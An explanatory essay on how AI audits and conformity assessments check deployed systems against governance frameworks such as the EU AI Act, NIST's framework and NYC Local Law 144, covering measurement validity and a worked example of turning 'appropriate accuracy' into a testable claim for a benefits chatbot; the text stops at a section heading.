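# Testing Whether Deployed AI Systems Meet the Requirements of Governance Frameworks

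## What do AI governance frameworks require, and what does an audit check?

AI governance frameworks are the laws, standards, guidelines and company policies that set out how organisations should build, test and use AI systems. An AI audit systematically checks a system and its records against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Audits are needed because a company's account of its system can differ from what people get when they use it. Suppose an employer screens job applicants with a chatbot whose documentation from the supplier gives an error rate of 2 per cent. The supplier measured that rate on tidy written answers in English, but the real applicants type on their phones, often in a second language, and the error rate for them is 9 per cent.

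A claim can mislead without anyone lying, as in this example, so the terms need to be fairly exact. A clause is one requirement in a framework, as worded there. A testable claim names a system, a behaviour, the conditions and a pass mark, so that a test could show it to be false. An example is "this chatbot misjudges at most 3 per cent of applicants who answer by phone". The deployed system is the whole product in use, including the model, its instructions, filters, data sources, settings and any human steps. The supplier's 2 per cent may be accurate for the model under favourable conditions but be weak evidence about the deployed system.

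*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) divides the methods for checking an AI system into two broad kinds, controls and tests. A control is an organisational or technical safeguard, such as a review step or a log, whose existence and operation an auditor can check. A test is a trial of how the system behaves under stated conditions. The paper matches methods to each requirement of the Act, and the mix varies a lot between requirements. All seven methods for human oversight are controls, whereas five of the seven for robustness are tests. Some of the tests are weaker than the label suggests. For stress testing, the assessor establishes whether the system "has been exposed to extreme loads", and a dated record of the trial could satisfy that whatever the result.

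### Five kinds of framework

AI governance frameworks contain process requirements, which concern what the organisation does, such as keeping logs, appointing a reviewer and writing down the risks, and behaviour requirements, which concern what the system does.

The EU AI Act is binding law. Its Articles 9 to 15 cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for the organisations that use the system, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They apply to "high-risk" systems, meaning AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI in listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and policing. Most of the requirements concern process. The European Commission's *Article 9* text requires a provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) to identify foreseeable risks, estimate them, take measures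 against them and keep reviewing the result until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". It also requires the provider to test the system before sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. The provider chooses the metrics and thresholds, which must be appropriate to the system's purpose.

Accuracy is treated similarly. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and requires the provider to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. Our chatbot supplier could declare its 2 per cent, but this behaviour requirement sets no threshold for deciding whether 2 per cent, or 9, is appropriate. The article directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

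The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, is voluntary guidance on process. It divides an organisation's work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The measure function includes measuring how systems behave, but the organisation decides what to measure and what results are acceptable. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, also concerns process. It specifies a management system for AI, and an outside body can certify that a company runs one. A certificate gives a buyer some assurance that the supplier has policies, assigned responsibilities and impact assessments, but it doesn't show how often the supplier's chatbot is wrong.

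Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar argue in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) that obligations like those in the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 presuppose that evaluators can break "accuracy" or "fairness" into measurable criteria, but offer limited guidance on how to do it. The three work for Eticas, a firm that sells audits, so they stand to benefit from this argument, but the wording of Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act supports it.

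Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The auditor examines the tool's behaviour by calculating how often it selects, or scores highly, people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. The law does not set a figure that the tool has to reach. Researchers who looked for published audits found few.

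Singapore's AI Verify is a voluntary testing scheme that the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched in 2022. Software tests examine a model's fairness, robustness and explainability, and a checklist of process questions covers matters that software cannot easily measure, such as accountability. Companies that take part receive a report, but there is no pass mark.

### What makes something an audit

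*Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) defines an audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the claims, expectations or standards that pertain to an AI system, a definition taken from a recent book by the Marquand House Collective. It sorts audits by who does them, what they look for, how, and when. An audit can cover the organisation's governance, the technical model or the product in its setting, and the results can differ between them. For example, the chatbot's supplier might have exemplary governance and an accurate model but still sell a product that fails one applicant in eleven.

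The timing of an audit matters for the same reason. Before deployment, an auditor has to guess how people will use the system, and will find the 9 per cent only if somebody thought to test phone use. After deployment, the auditor can examine what the system did, but by then its errors have already affected applicants.

Four kinds of auditor are common. A developer can audit itself, and Diakopoulos thinks the value of this depends on how much power and independence the internal unit has; if the product team does the work, "evaluation" or "assurance" would be a better name than "audit". A customer can audit a supplier, as our employer might before signing a contract, although customers often see only outputs and paperwork. Independent parties, such as audit firms, university researchers and journalists, can also audit a system. So can a regulator, which, unlike the others, has legal powers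 to demand records.

Independence comes in degrees, and it may conflict with the need to understand the system. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reported in September 2026 that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit entails. Krywko interviewed the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. But he also warned against a proposal to seat outside evaluators inside AI companies, because auditors who go for Friday drinks with the staff find it difficult to criticise them. Auditors would probably find it hard to get full access to staff without becoming somewhat close to them.

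People often use "audit" loosely to mean a benchmark or a red-team exercise, both of which are narrower. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, usually run on a model by itself so that its score can be compared with other models' scores. A red-team exercise is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail. A successful attack proves that the failure is possible, but not how often ordinary users will encounter it. Benchmarks and red-team exercises can both supply evidence for an audit, which adds the criteria and the judgement. Buscemi and colleagues list red teaming as one of the tests relevant to Article 15.

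An example from Galdon Clavell and colleagues shows the difference between a benchmark and an audit. They took published benchmark results on how often an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 revealed email addresses placed in its input. The model revealed none when simply asked, 51 per cent after seeing one example of such a disclosure, and 84 per cent after seeing three. A benchmark only reports these rates, but Eticas also applied its own severity bands, under which 84 per cent means that the model is effectively unprotected, and gave the bottom grade, E. However, the benchmark tested the model alone, not a deployed system. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call the figures a proxy for a live audit, and they report from their own practice that deployed systems behave differently under live queries than in a benchmark run.

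An audit also cannot enforce anything by itself. As Diakopoulos stresses, it produces information, which regulators, courts, customers or the public may or may not act on.

### Conformity assessment, including self-assessment

Under the AI Act, a provider may not sell a high-risk system in the EU until the system has gone through conformity assessment. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that in general EU law this term means demonstrating that a product, process or service meets specified requirements. The assessment procedure depends on the kind of system.

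For most of the listed sensitive uses, including hiring, education and law enforcement, the provider assesses itself. The European Commission's *Article 43* text calls this "internal control" and provides for no outside body. The steps, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* reproduces, are short:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17 of the Act.
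2. It examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the requirements.
3. It verifies that the design and development process, and the plans for monitoring the system after sale, are consistent with that documentation.

All three steps judge the system's behaviour from test results already on file, which Article 9 requires the provider to produce. None of them includes a new test of the finished product. The supplier of the screening chatbot could therefore complete all three in good faith using its 2 per cent figure. Monitoring after sale should eventually reveal the 9 per cent figure.

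Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, can face a stricter procedure in which they are assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body can see the training and test data where relevant, demand further tests, and run its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It can access the trained model and its parameters only after other means have proved insufficient. It also carries out periodic audits afterwards. A provider may choose self-assessment instead, but only if it has fully applied official standards or specifications that cover the requirements.

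AI in regulated products goes through the assessment procedure that the product's own law prescribes, with the AI requirements added. An AI component in such a product counts as high-risk only if that law already requires an outside assessment. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, argue that this classification neglects risks specific to AI. They also note a wider criticism in the literature that private assessors have contracts with the companies they assess.

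A system that has passed an assessment needs a new one after a substantial modification. If the system continues to learn after it is sold, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not require another assessment.

### Where the law and its standards stand in December 2026

The duties in Articles 9 to 15 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed sensitive uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. According to its preamble, the dates moved because the technical standards and the national authorities were behind schedule.

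The regulation also clarifies that a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and that further units of the same type and model share the exemption. A screening chatbot that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore, in principle, stay on sale for years without meeting Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

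The delayed standards are meant to supply details that the articles leave out. The Commission requests them from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews whether a finished standard accurately reflects the law and, if so, submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. It then becomes a harmonised standard with legal effect, which means authorities presume that a system conforming to it meets the requirements it covers.

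Work on the standards has been slow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated on 21 October 2026, records a May 2023 request for the standards with a deadline of April 2025, later extended to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines. In October 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they adopted an exceptional package of measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The package includes a small drafting group for six of the most delayed drafts.

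Only one harmonised standard has taken legal effect so far. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. EN 18286 is a process standard that specifies the provider's quality management system under Article 17, which lies outside the group of articles on accuracy and robustness. A provider can now earn a presumption of conformity with Article 17, but it still has no harmonised standard against which to judge its chatbot's error rate. The claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that "This standard changes everything" therefore seems overstated. The other standards were all still in development on 21 October, with ten weeks of the target quarter left.

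The lack of standards affects who can assess some systems. If the high-risk duties applied today, providers of biometric systems could not choose self-assessment, because the standards they would have to apply in full do not exist. The Commission could adopt common specifications as a substitute. Providers of hiring tools would still assess their own systems, but they would have less to assess them against.

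The people who write the remaining standards will decide much of what "appropriate" accuracy means in practice, and how they do so is now disputed. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, whose office investigates maladministration in EU institutions, called on the Commission to make the drafting more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

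## Why do words such as "fair" and "robust" not settle what a system must do?

The delayed standards matter because the wording of the articles leaves much undefined. *MARLA* (2026), a paper on how regulators and companies learn to apply the AI Act, contrasts an engineer and a lawyer dealing with robustness. The engineer looks for a benchmark and a numerical threshold, while the lawyer turns to Article 15 and thinks about obligations and the state of the art. Both may do their jobs well without ever discussing the same thing. Social scientists have long had a similar problem measuring contested ideas such as democracy and ideology, and some AI researchers now borrow their methods.

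### From a word to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, divide measurement into four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a word. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, which connects the word to observable things. The measurement instrument is the procedure that produces numbers, such as a scoring formula or guidelines for human raters. The measurements are the numbers it produces.

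Suppose the employer from the previous section has a contract requiring the screening chatbot to be "free from bias". The background concept is broad, since the phrase could mean that the chatbot treats similar applicants alike, passes similar shares of each group, avoids insulting anyone, or helps to correct past injustice. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call fairness "essentially contested", meaning that people have different and sometimes conflicting ideas of it, so no single test could cover them all.

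The employer and the supplier therefore each write a definition. The employer counts the chatbot as free from bias if it passes the same share of applicants writing in their second language as of those writing in their first. The supplier compares only the qualified applicants in each group, and requires the chatbot to pass the same share of them. The employer can defend its definition by arguing that judgements about who is qualified may contain the prejudice that the clause is meant to remove. The supplier can reply that the chatbot is meant to turn down unqualified applicants, even if they make up a larger share of one group.

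They agree on how to take the measurements. Applicants state their own language background, and two recruiters decide who is qualified without seeing the chatbot's verdicts. The following measurements are invented.

| | First-language applicants | Second-language applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Qualified | 100 | 50 |
| Qualified and passed | 80 | 40 |
| Unqualified and passed | 10 | 15 |
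| Share of all applicants passed | 45% | 27.5% |
| Share of qualified applicants passed | 80% | 80% |

The chatbot fails under the employer's definition but passes under the supplier's. Both calculations are correct, and testing another ten thousand applicants would not show which definition to use.

One such dispute concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool used in the US justice system to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists found that it wrongly scored Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk score corresponded to the same probability of reoffending in both groups. Researchers later proved that a tool like COMPAS cannot be fair in both senses when the groups' reoffending rates differ. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides held different ideas of fairness, and that the mathematics hid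 a choice about values from the people most affected by it.

Wallach and colleagues want the definition written down separately from the instrument so that people who cannot read code can object to it. In their example, a team measures demeaning text by counting patterns such as comparisons of a social group to animals or a disease. Someone from one of the groups might point out that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational".

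AI researchers often test for a property without defining it precisely. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, define a stereotype only in general terms, so the crowdworkers who helped to build them had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half used a contested definition or none. Slightly under half came with no argument or evidence that they measured the intended property. An auditor who uses an existing benchmark also adopts its definition, and may have difficulty finding out what that definition is.

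### Does the measure capture the property?

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the property that its users say it measures. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven forms, of which four are especially useful in an audit:

- A measure has content validity if it covers the whole property and nothing else. COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which leaves out undetected crimes and includes false arrests.
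- It has convergent validity if it agrees with other sound measures of the same property. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave the American teacher Sarah Wysocki a low score, although her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents all thought highly of her.
- It has discriminant validity if it does not track some other property by accident. Auditors who use a language model to grade a chatbot's answers risk a failure here, because such graders often confuse fluency with relevance, as Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues report in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025).
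- It has consequential validity if acting on it has acceptable effects. When school districts used teacher scores to decide who kept their jobs, teachers had a reason to drill pupils for the tests.

The other three forms concern whether the results look plausible, predict related facts and support well-established hypotheses.

Agreement between two measures is weaker evidence if they share a flaw. COMPAS would probably agree quite well with other tools that count arrests as crimes. Chehbouni and colleagues find a similar weakness in research on automated graders, which usually validates the graders by comparing their scores with human ratings. In SummEval, a popular set of rated summaries, people compared five summaries at a time on a scale from 1 to 5. Later papers asked language models to rate the same summaries for "fluency" using other scales and sometimes other definitions, or no definition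 at all, so a high correlation with the human ratings would be hard to interpret.

Validity also differs from reliability, which means getting similar results when nothing relevant has changed. One New York teacher with over 26 years of experience scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next, so that measure was unreliable. A reliable measure could still be invalid if it consistently measured something other than effectiveness.

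The frameworks partly address validity. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) points out that Article 10 of the AI Act covers assumptions about what a provider's data measure and represent. The playbook that accompanies NIST's framework goes further and discusses stand-ins for qualities such as honesty and "hireability", but it is voluntary guidance. Mukundan and colleagues want institutions to state and defend each inference they draw about a person, which neither text clearly requires.

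### Five sources of mismatch

A system's behaviour can differ from what a clause requires in at least five ways, which are worth distinguishing because they need different remedies.

Sometimes one word covers several properties that are measured differently. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) found that computer vision researchers use "robust" for plain accuracy on unseen images, accuracy on images from a new source, coping with blur and noise, and resistance to deliberate attack. The paper proposes that anyone who uses the word should say what must stay stable and under which disturbances. Two medical studies that used the same broad type of neural network to detect disease in images show why this is needed. The kidney cancer study altered tissue images with six kinds of attack, while the tuberculosis study trained a model on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen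 and tested it on American ones. Both teams could reasonably report on "robustness", but the cancer model might fail in another country and the tuberculosis model might fail under attack.

In other cases the chosen measure doesn't capture the property it is meant to measure. Mukundan and colleagues describe a hiring system that predicts how long people will stay in a job. The employer treats a short predicted stay as a lack of diligence, although people also leave because conditions are bad or another firm pays more. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) describes a similar case, in which past salary stands in for "employee quality". Better predictions would not fix either measure, because a system can forecast departures or salaries accurately without measuring diligence or quality.

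Mukundan and colleagues use a standard result from statistics to show how this happens. Let Y be a student's performance at university, X₁ the score on an admission test and X₂ the quality of the student's school, and suppose that Y = α + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + ε, where ε is the part that neither factor explains. A university that leaves school quality out of its model will find a different slope for test scores:

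b₁ = β₁ + β₂ × Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁)

If β₁ is 0.5, β₂ is 0.4 and the ratio on the right is 0.5, the university finds a slope of 0.7, which is 0.2 higher than β₁ because of schooling. The model may still predict grades well, but a low score partly reflects the applicant's school, so the university can't read it simply as a low capacity to learn.

Some measures do capture what they are meant to. Diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, has a clinical definition and leaves visible signs on the retina, so there is good reason to think a photograph contains the relevant information. Researchers have found high agreement between detection software and ophthalmologists. By contrast, the AI Act's preamble cites scientific limitations of systems that infer emotions from biometric data. The Act bans most such systems in workplaces and schools instead of leaving providers to judge whether their measures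 are valid.

Some clauses, such as Article 15's "appropriate level of accuracy", give no pass mark. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) shows that a provider must make three other choices before a pass mark makes sense: which metrics to use, how to weigh them against each other, and which people's data to test on. Its opening example is an app claimed to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8 per cent accuracy. If two people in a thousand have melanoma, a program that always outputs "no melanoma" is also 99.8 per cent accurate, but it finds none of the cases. A more informative report would give the share of melanomas that the app finds (its recall) and the share of its alarms that are correct (its precision).

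The provider still has to decide how accurate the system must be. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, an app that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients should do better than the dermatologist, whereas one that only supplements visits to a family doctor might do less well and still be useful. It is also unclear whether the provider should compare the app with an average dermatologist or the best one, and whether the whole margin of error has to lie above the threshold. The Commission's request for standards describes accuracy as the capability to perform the task for which the system was designed. Accuracy therefore can't be treated as a single statistic, but the request doesn't set a minimum level.

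Like the management standards in the previous section, a clause on human oversight may regulate process without specifying behaviour. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the government adopted in 2019 for its own systems, has required that a human make the final decision in high-risk cases. An official who approves every recommendation within five seconds would meet that requirement. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems*, a 2024 article on public purchasing rules, warns that people may rely too much on a system that behaves well most of the time, and may treat its prediction as new evidence when it comes from the same file they have just read. A clause about behaviour would have to specify something like how many wrong recommendations the official must catch.

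Finally, a rule may have been written with a different kind of system in mind. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, argue that Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act suit predictive AI, which gives a score or a label, better than generative AI, which writes open-ended text. They checked whether engineers could implement each requirement as written for a system built on a language model, and identified seven gaps.

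| Duty in the AI Act | Difficulty with a generative system |
|---|---|
| Data governance (Article 10) | The same question can produce different answers, and the system may look up different documents each time |
| Documentation of training data (Articles 11 and 53) | Behaviour depends partly on a store of documents that may change daily |
| Continuous risk management (Article 9) | New instructions or documents change behaviour without clearly counting as a "substantial modification" |
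| Human oversight (Article 14) | An AI agent can complete a series of actions before a person could intervene |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | The range of possible answers has no limit, so the usual error measures do not carry over |
| Identification of foreseeable risks (Article 9) | Some abilities, and the risks that come with them, appear only after training |
| Examination for bias (Article 10) | Bias may lie in tone, caution or level of detail, with no fixed outcome to compare |

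Paul and Nandy's paper presents a framework of automated checks, and they kept only gaps that such checks could address, so their list is selective. Some of the gaps are also less specific to generative AI than they suggest. For example, the missing number in Article 15 is as much of a problem for a melanoma detector as for a chatbot. The gap about updates is more convincing. In their illustration, a company assesses an advice chatbot and three weeks later updates the documents it draws on. The rate of invented answers rises from 4 to 9 per cent, but no new conformity assessment follows because the model itself is unchanged. Article 9 still requires the provider to keep reviewing the risks, but the law does not clearly set a date or a trigger for checking whether the rate has changed.

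*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) goes further, objecting that Article 14 treats oversight as a relationship between minds because it requires overseers to "properly understand" a system's capacities and limitations and "correctly interpret" its output. This seems overstated, since one can ask a crane operator to understand a crane without attributing a mind to it. The paper makes a better practical point, which is that a company could show that its system behaves consistently today without having safeguards to keep it consistent, such as fixing the version in use or being able to return to an earlier one.

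### What could experts check in two procurement checklists?

Before adopting a requirement, a government could ask whether anyone can check it. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* did this for two sets of public-sector criteria: the Canadian directive and *AI Procurement in a Box*, a World Economic Forum guide that 200 people from government, universities and industry helped to produce. For each area, the article separated what well-qualified reviewers could check with existing methods from what would need new technical methods and what would need other disciplines, such as law or social science.

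Reviewers could measure how often the people who labelled training data disagreed, but they could not say what a given amount of disagreement implied for the safety of a self-driving car trained on that data. Deciding what counts as proper consent to the use of data required legal and social judgement. Monitoring was fairly easy once somebody had chosen a metric. But watching many metrics at once could produce a lot of false alarms, and no technical method could determine which metrics mattered in a particular hospital or benefits office.

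Both checklists also called for a "meaningful explanation" of individual decisions. Reviewers could find the smallest change to an application that would have reversed the outcome, if someone had defined how to measure the difference between two applications. But whether this explanation was meaningful depended on the person and the situation. In the article's example, someone distrusts a COVID test based on voice recordings, and an ordinary COVID test might help that person more than an explanation of the voice features.

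Each of the article's seven areas contained all three kinds of demand. Fairness was not a separate area, because the checklists spread it across several criteria. The article gives no counts, and no reviewers tried out the checks, so it is best read as expert opinion. Its 2024 list of missing technical methods is probably somewhat out of date. The questions for law and social science should stay relevant longer, since better software would not answer them.

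### The case for open wording, and its cost

The open wording in EU product law is deliberate. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that such laws set only "essential requirements", which state the results to achieve or the risks to address. Leaving the technical detail to standards lets the law cover many products and remain applicable as technology changes.

Open wording is a reasonable way to write a rule for very different uses. Tamponi and colleagues compare a filter that selects safe videos for children with a system that looks for shoplifters. The filter should let almost nothing harmful through, even if it blocks many harmless videos, whereas a shop may accept false alarms to catch most thieves. A law that prescribed one metric for both would be wrong for one of them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work across all the high-risk uses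 in the AI Act. Open wording is also easier to apply to new technology. If Article 15 had named an error measure for classifiers, it would offer little guidance on a chatbot that writes free text, but the word "appropriate" still applies.

Broad wording is defensible only if somebody fills in the detail before the duty applies. Under the EU's guidance on product rules, essential requirements should be precise enough for experts to write specifications from them, and for authorities to assess compliance even where no standard exists. This approach has worked in many traditional product sectors. But in April 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standard, benchmark, guideline or case law for the AI Act's accuracy requirement, and the planned standard on accuracy and robustness was still unfinished in October.

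Even a finished standard may not narrow the choice much. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that European standards bodies usually avoid hard value questions, and that scientists do not agree on acceptable error rates across so many fields. They expect the standard to describe how a provider should select, measure and document its metrics, but to let the provider set the pass mark. This is the biggest drawback of open wording, because a company that assesses itself can choose an easy test and pass it honestly. Tamponi and colleagues fear arbitrary choices and superficial compliance for much the same reason.

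Democratic control is also weakened if a standard settles what counts as acceptable, because a technical committee will have made a decision that affects job applicants and patients. Copyright restricts access to standards, and Tamponi and colleagues report that researchers often rely on other definitions of robustness as a result. The European Ombudsman's call for more transparency in the drafting of AI standards therefore concerns the content of the law as well as administrative procedure.

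Raposo (2026) makes the companies' complaint in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the AI Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes made by the 2026 amendment are "more cosmetic than real". An auditor may worry instead that Article 15 demands too little. Both complaints make sense if nobody can tell how much is enough, because a cautious provider may then do far more than necessary while a careless one does very little.

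Tamponi and colleagues suggest keeping the general standards and adding specific ones for fields such as healthcare, with a shared collection of tests that experts can update as methods change. The Commission's request already allows for standards of this kind. The proposal would keep the law flexible and give auditors more definite criteria to check, but the standards bodies, which are late with the first few standards, would have to write many more.

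## How is a clause turned into a claim that a test can refute?

If a law lets the provider set the pass mark, somebody at the provider has to turn the wording into something that a test can settle. The work has seven steps:

1. Isolate the duty and establish who owes it.
2. Split it into sub-requirements that can fail separately.
3. Name the system, the behaviour, the conditions and the people affected.
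4. Choose a measure and justify it.
5. Fix the acceptance criterion, meaning the result that counts as a pass, before testing.
6. State which result would refute the claim.
7. Record every choice so that others can contest it.

### "Appropriate" accuracy for a benefits chatbot

Suppose a city's benefits office wants a chatbot on its website that tells residents whether they qualify for housing support. A software company builds it from another developer's general-purpose language model, a store of benefit rules, instructions and a filter for unsafe answers. All figures in this example are hypothetical. The clause to be tested is Article 15's "appropriate level of accuracy".

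A lawyer first has to settle whether the clause applies. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. A chatbot that tells people whether they qualify plausibly falls under it, but one that only gave the office's opening hours would not. The duty then rests on the software company, as the provider. The developer of the language model has separate duties, such as publishing a summary of its training data. Paul and Nandy argue that a company building on someone else's model should check that this summary exists, and document only the layers it controls, such as its own training examples and its document store. But the company can't meet Article 15 by quoting the model developer's accuracy figures, because the article applies to the whole system.

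Accuracy covers at least four things here: the chatbot must judge eligibility correctly, state the right amount, list the right documents and deadlines, and refer people to staff when it lacks the facts. A chatbot could get every deadline right and still misjudge eligibility, so an average over all four would hide the most important failure. A resident wrongly told they qualify wastes an afternoon on a form, but one wrongly told they don't may never apply, and nobody at the office will find out. The company writes a claim for each kind of error, and this section works through the one about wrong refusals.

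The system is version 2.3 of the chatbot as installed on the office's website, with the rules in force on 1 March. The behaviour is the chatbot's verdict at the end of a conversation. The people affected are eligible residents, many of whom type on phones, leave out important facts or write in a second language. To reproduce those conditions, the company takes 1,000 past applications from eligible people. For each one, a tester reads a summary of the applicant's circumstances and describes them to the chatbot in their own words. The sample contains only people who applied, so it leaves out anyone put off by earlier bad advice.

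The company measures the wrong-refusal rate, the share of eligible people who the chatbot says do not qualify. Two caseworkers confirm from the full file that each applicant was eligible, without seeing what the chatbot said, and a third settles disagreements. User ratings would be a poor proxy, though cheaper to collect, because a person who has been wrongly refused usually can't tell. The company also measures the share of eligible people who get a correct and definite answer, because a chatbot that told everyone to contact the office would never wrongly refuse anybody.

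The company then sets its acceptance criterion as a wrong-refusal rate below 3 per cent and a correct, definite answer for at least 80 per cent. It chose 3 per cent because the office's telephone advisers wrongly discouraged 4 per cent of eligible callers last year, and a caller can at least argue with an adviser. It writes both figures down before the first test, as Article 9 requires. If it waited for the results and the wrong-refusal rate was 3.6 per cent, somebody would probably argue for a limit of 4 per cent.

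The company also has to decide how to treat chance, because 1,000 cases give only an estimate. If the chatbot wrongly refuses 19 people or fewer, the whole 95 per cent margin of error lies below 3 per cent. If it wrongly refuses 42 or more, the whole margin lies above 3 per cent and the claim is refuted. A count from 20 to 41 leaves the matter open. The company counts an open result as a fail, because the provider has to demonstrate compliance. The chatbot also fails if it gives fewer than 800 correct and definite answers, however few people it wrongly refuses.

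The finished claim reads: "When eligible residents describe their circumstances in their own words, version 2.3 of the chatbot, with the rules in force on 1 March, tells fewer than 3 per cent of them that they do not qualify, and gives at least 80 per cent a correct and definite answer." By contrast, no test result could contradict "the chatbot is designed to provide accurate information". "The company has documented the chatbot's accuracy" can be refuted, but only by checking the company's files. A checklist for Article 15 by Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, has a yes-or-no item on whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy and error rates, which any written figure would satisfy. It treats whether the thresholds suit the intended use as a separate question that needs judgement in context.

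That judgement is the reason for keeping a record. Sözen Esen (2026) argues in *The Translation Layer* that auditing frameworks help define compliance as well as record it. The company has in effect made a legal rule for this chatbot, and people with other interests could reasonably have made a different one.

| Choice | What the company recorded | A possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| Error that counts | Eligible people told that they do not qualify | The office also loses staff time when ineligible people apply |
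| Cases | 1,000 past applications | People who never applied may have more complicated lives |
| Correct verdict | Two caseworkers, with a third to settle disagreements | All three may share a reading of the rules that a court would reject |
| Pass mark | Below 3 per cent, because telephone advisers reached 4 | A welfare charity may think 4 per cent was already a scandal |
| Open results | Count as a fail | The company must pay for more cases to pass a chatbot that may be good enough |

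None of these objections shows that the company made a mistake. But the table lets a critic say which choice to change and ask for the test to be rerun, whereas a critic with only the statement "the chatbot met its accuracy target" can do little except distrust it.

### A map from articles to activities

Several groups have published translations of the whole AI Act, and they differ in how many of the seven steps they complete. Buscemi and colleagues did the early steps most thoroughly. They started from seven principles that an EU expert group drew up in 2019, such as transparency and human oversight, and added four categories for duties that the principles only partly cover: quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. They split these eleven requirements into 48 sub-requirements and attached 66 activities, most of them taken from a published standard,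 an auditors' manual or the research literature. Each activity is either a control or a test, and applies to one or more of the data, the model, the organisation's processes and the final product.

Of the 66 activities, 53 are controls and 13 are tests. The final product is a target of 25 activities, which sounds like a lot, but only six of those are tests:

- red teaming
- checking explanations of individual outputs
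- checking images that highlight what the model relied on
- tracking energy use
- watching for anomalies and new hazards after release
- compiling evidence of performance and robustness

Only the last two target the final product alone, and compiling evidence mostly means collecting other people's results. Neither fairness test targets the final product. An assessor could therefore work through nearly the whole map and learn a lot about the supplier of the benefits chatbot but little about what the chatbot tells residents.

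Much remains to be done on accuracy. Under "accuracy and uncertainty", the map lists only one activity, reviewing whether the model's confidence matches its performance. A chatbot that was 60 per cent sure of every verdict and right 60 per cent of the time would pass this review, even though 40 per cent of its verdicts were wrong. The evidence of performance in the technical documentation would have to show whether the model is accurate enough, but the map gives neither a measure nor a pass mark for that evidence.

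Buscemi and colleagues tried the map on a real system, an AI tool at the Swedish vehicle maker Scania that detects cyberattacks on the networks inside vehicles. Some entries describe past tests, such as an evaluation under heavy simulated traffic and a trial with synthetic attacks. Others give instructions, such as to provide the detection rate and the delay under high traffic. No entry states the detection rate that the tool must reach. The entry for fairness in data is about balancing the attack data, which is sensible engineering but concerns kinds of attack rather than groups of people. Buscemi and colleagues meant the map as a shared reference for others to extend, and did not intend to prescribe how to verify a system. It works well as a list of places to look, but a company would be misusing it if it treated it as a complete set of tests.

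### Borrowing benchmarks

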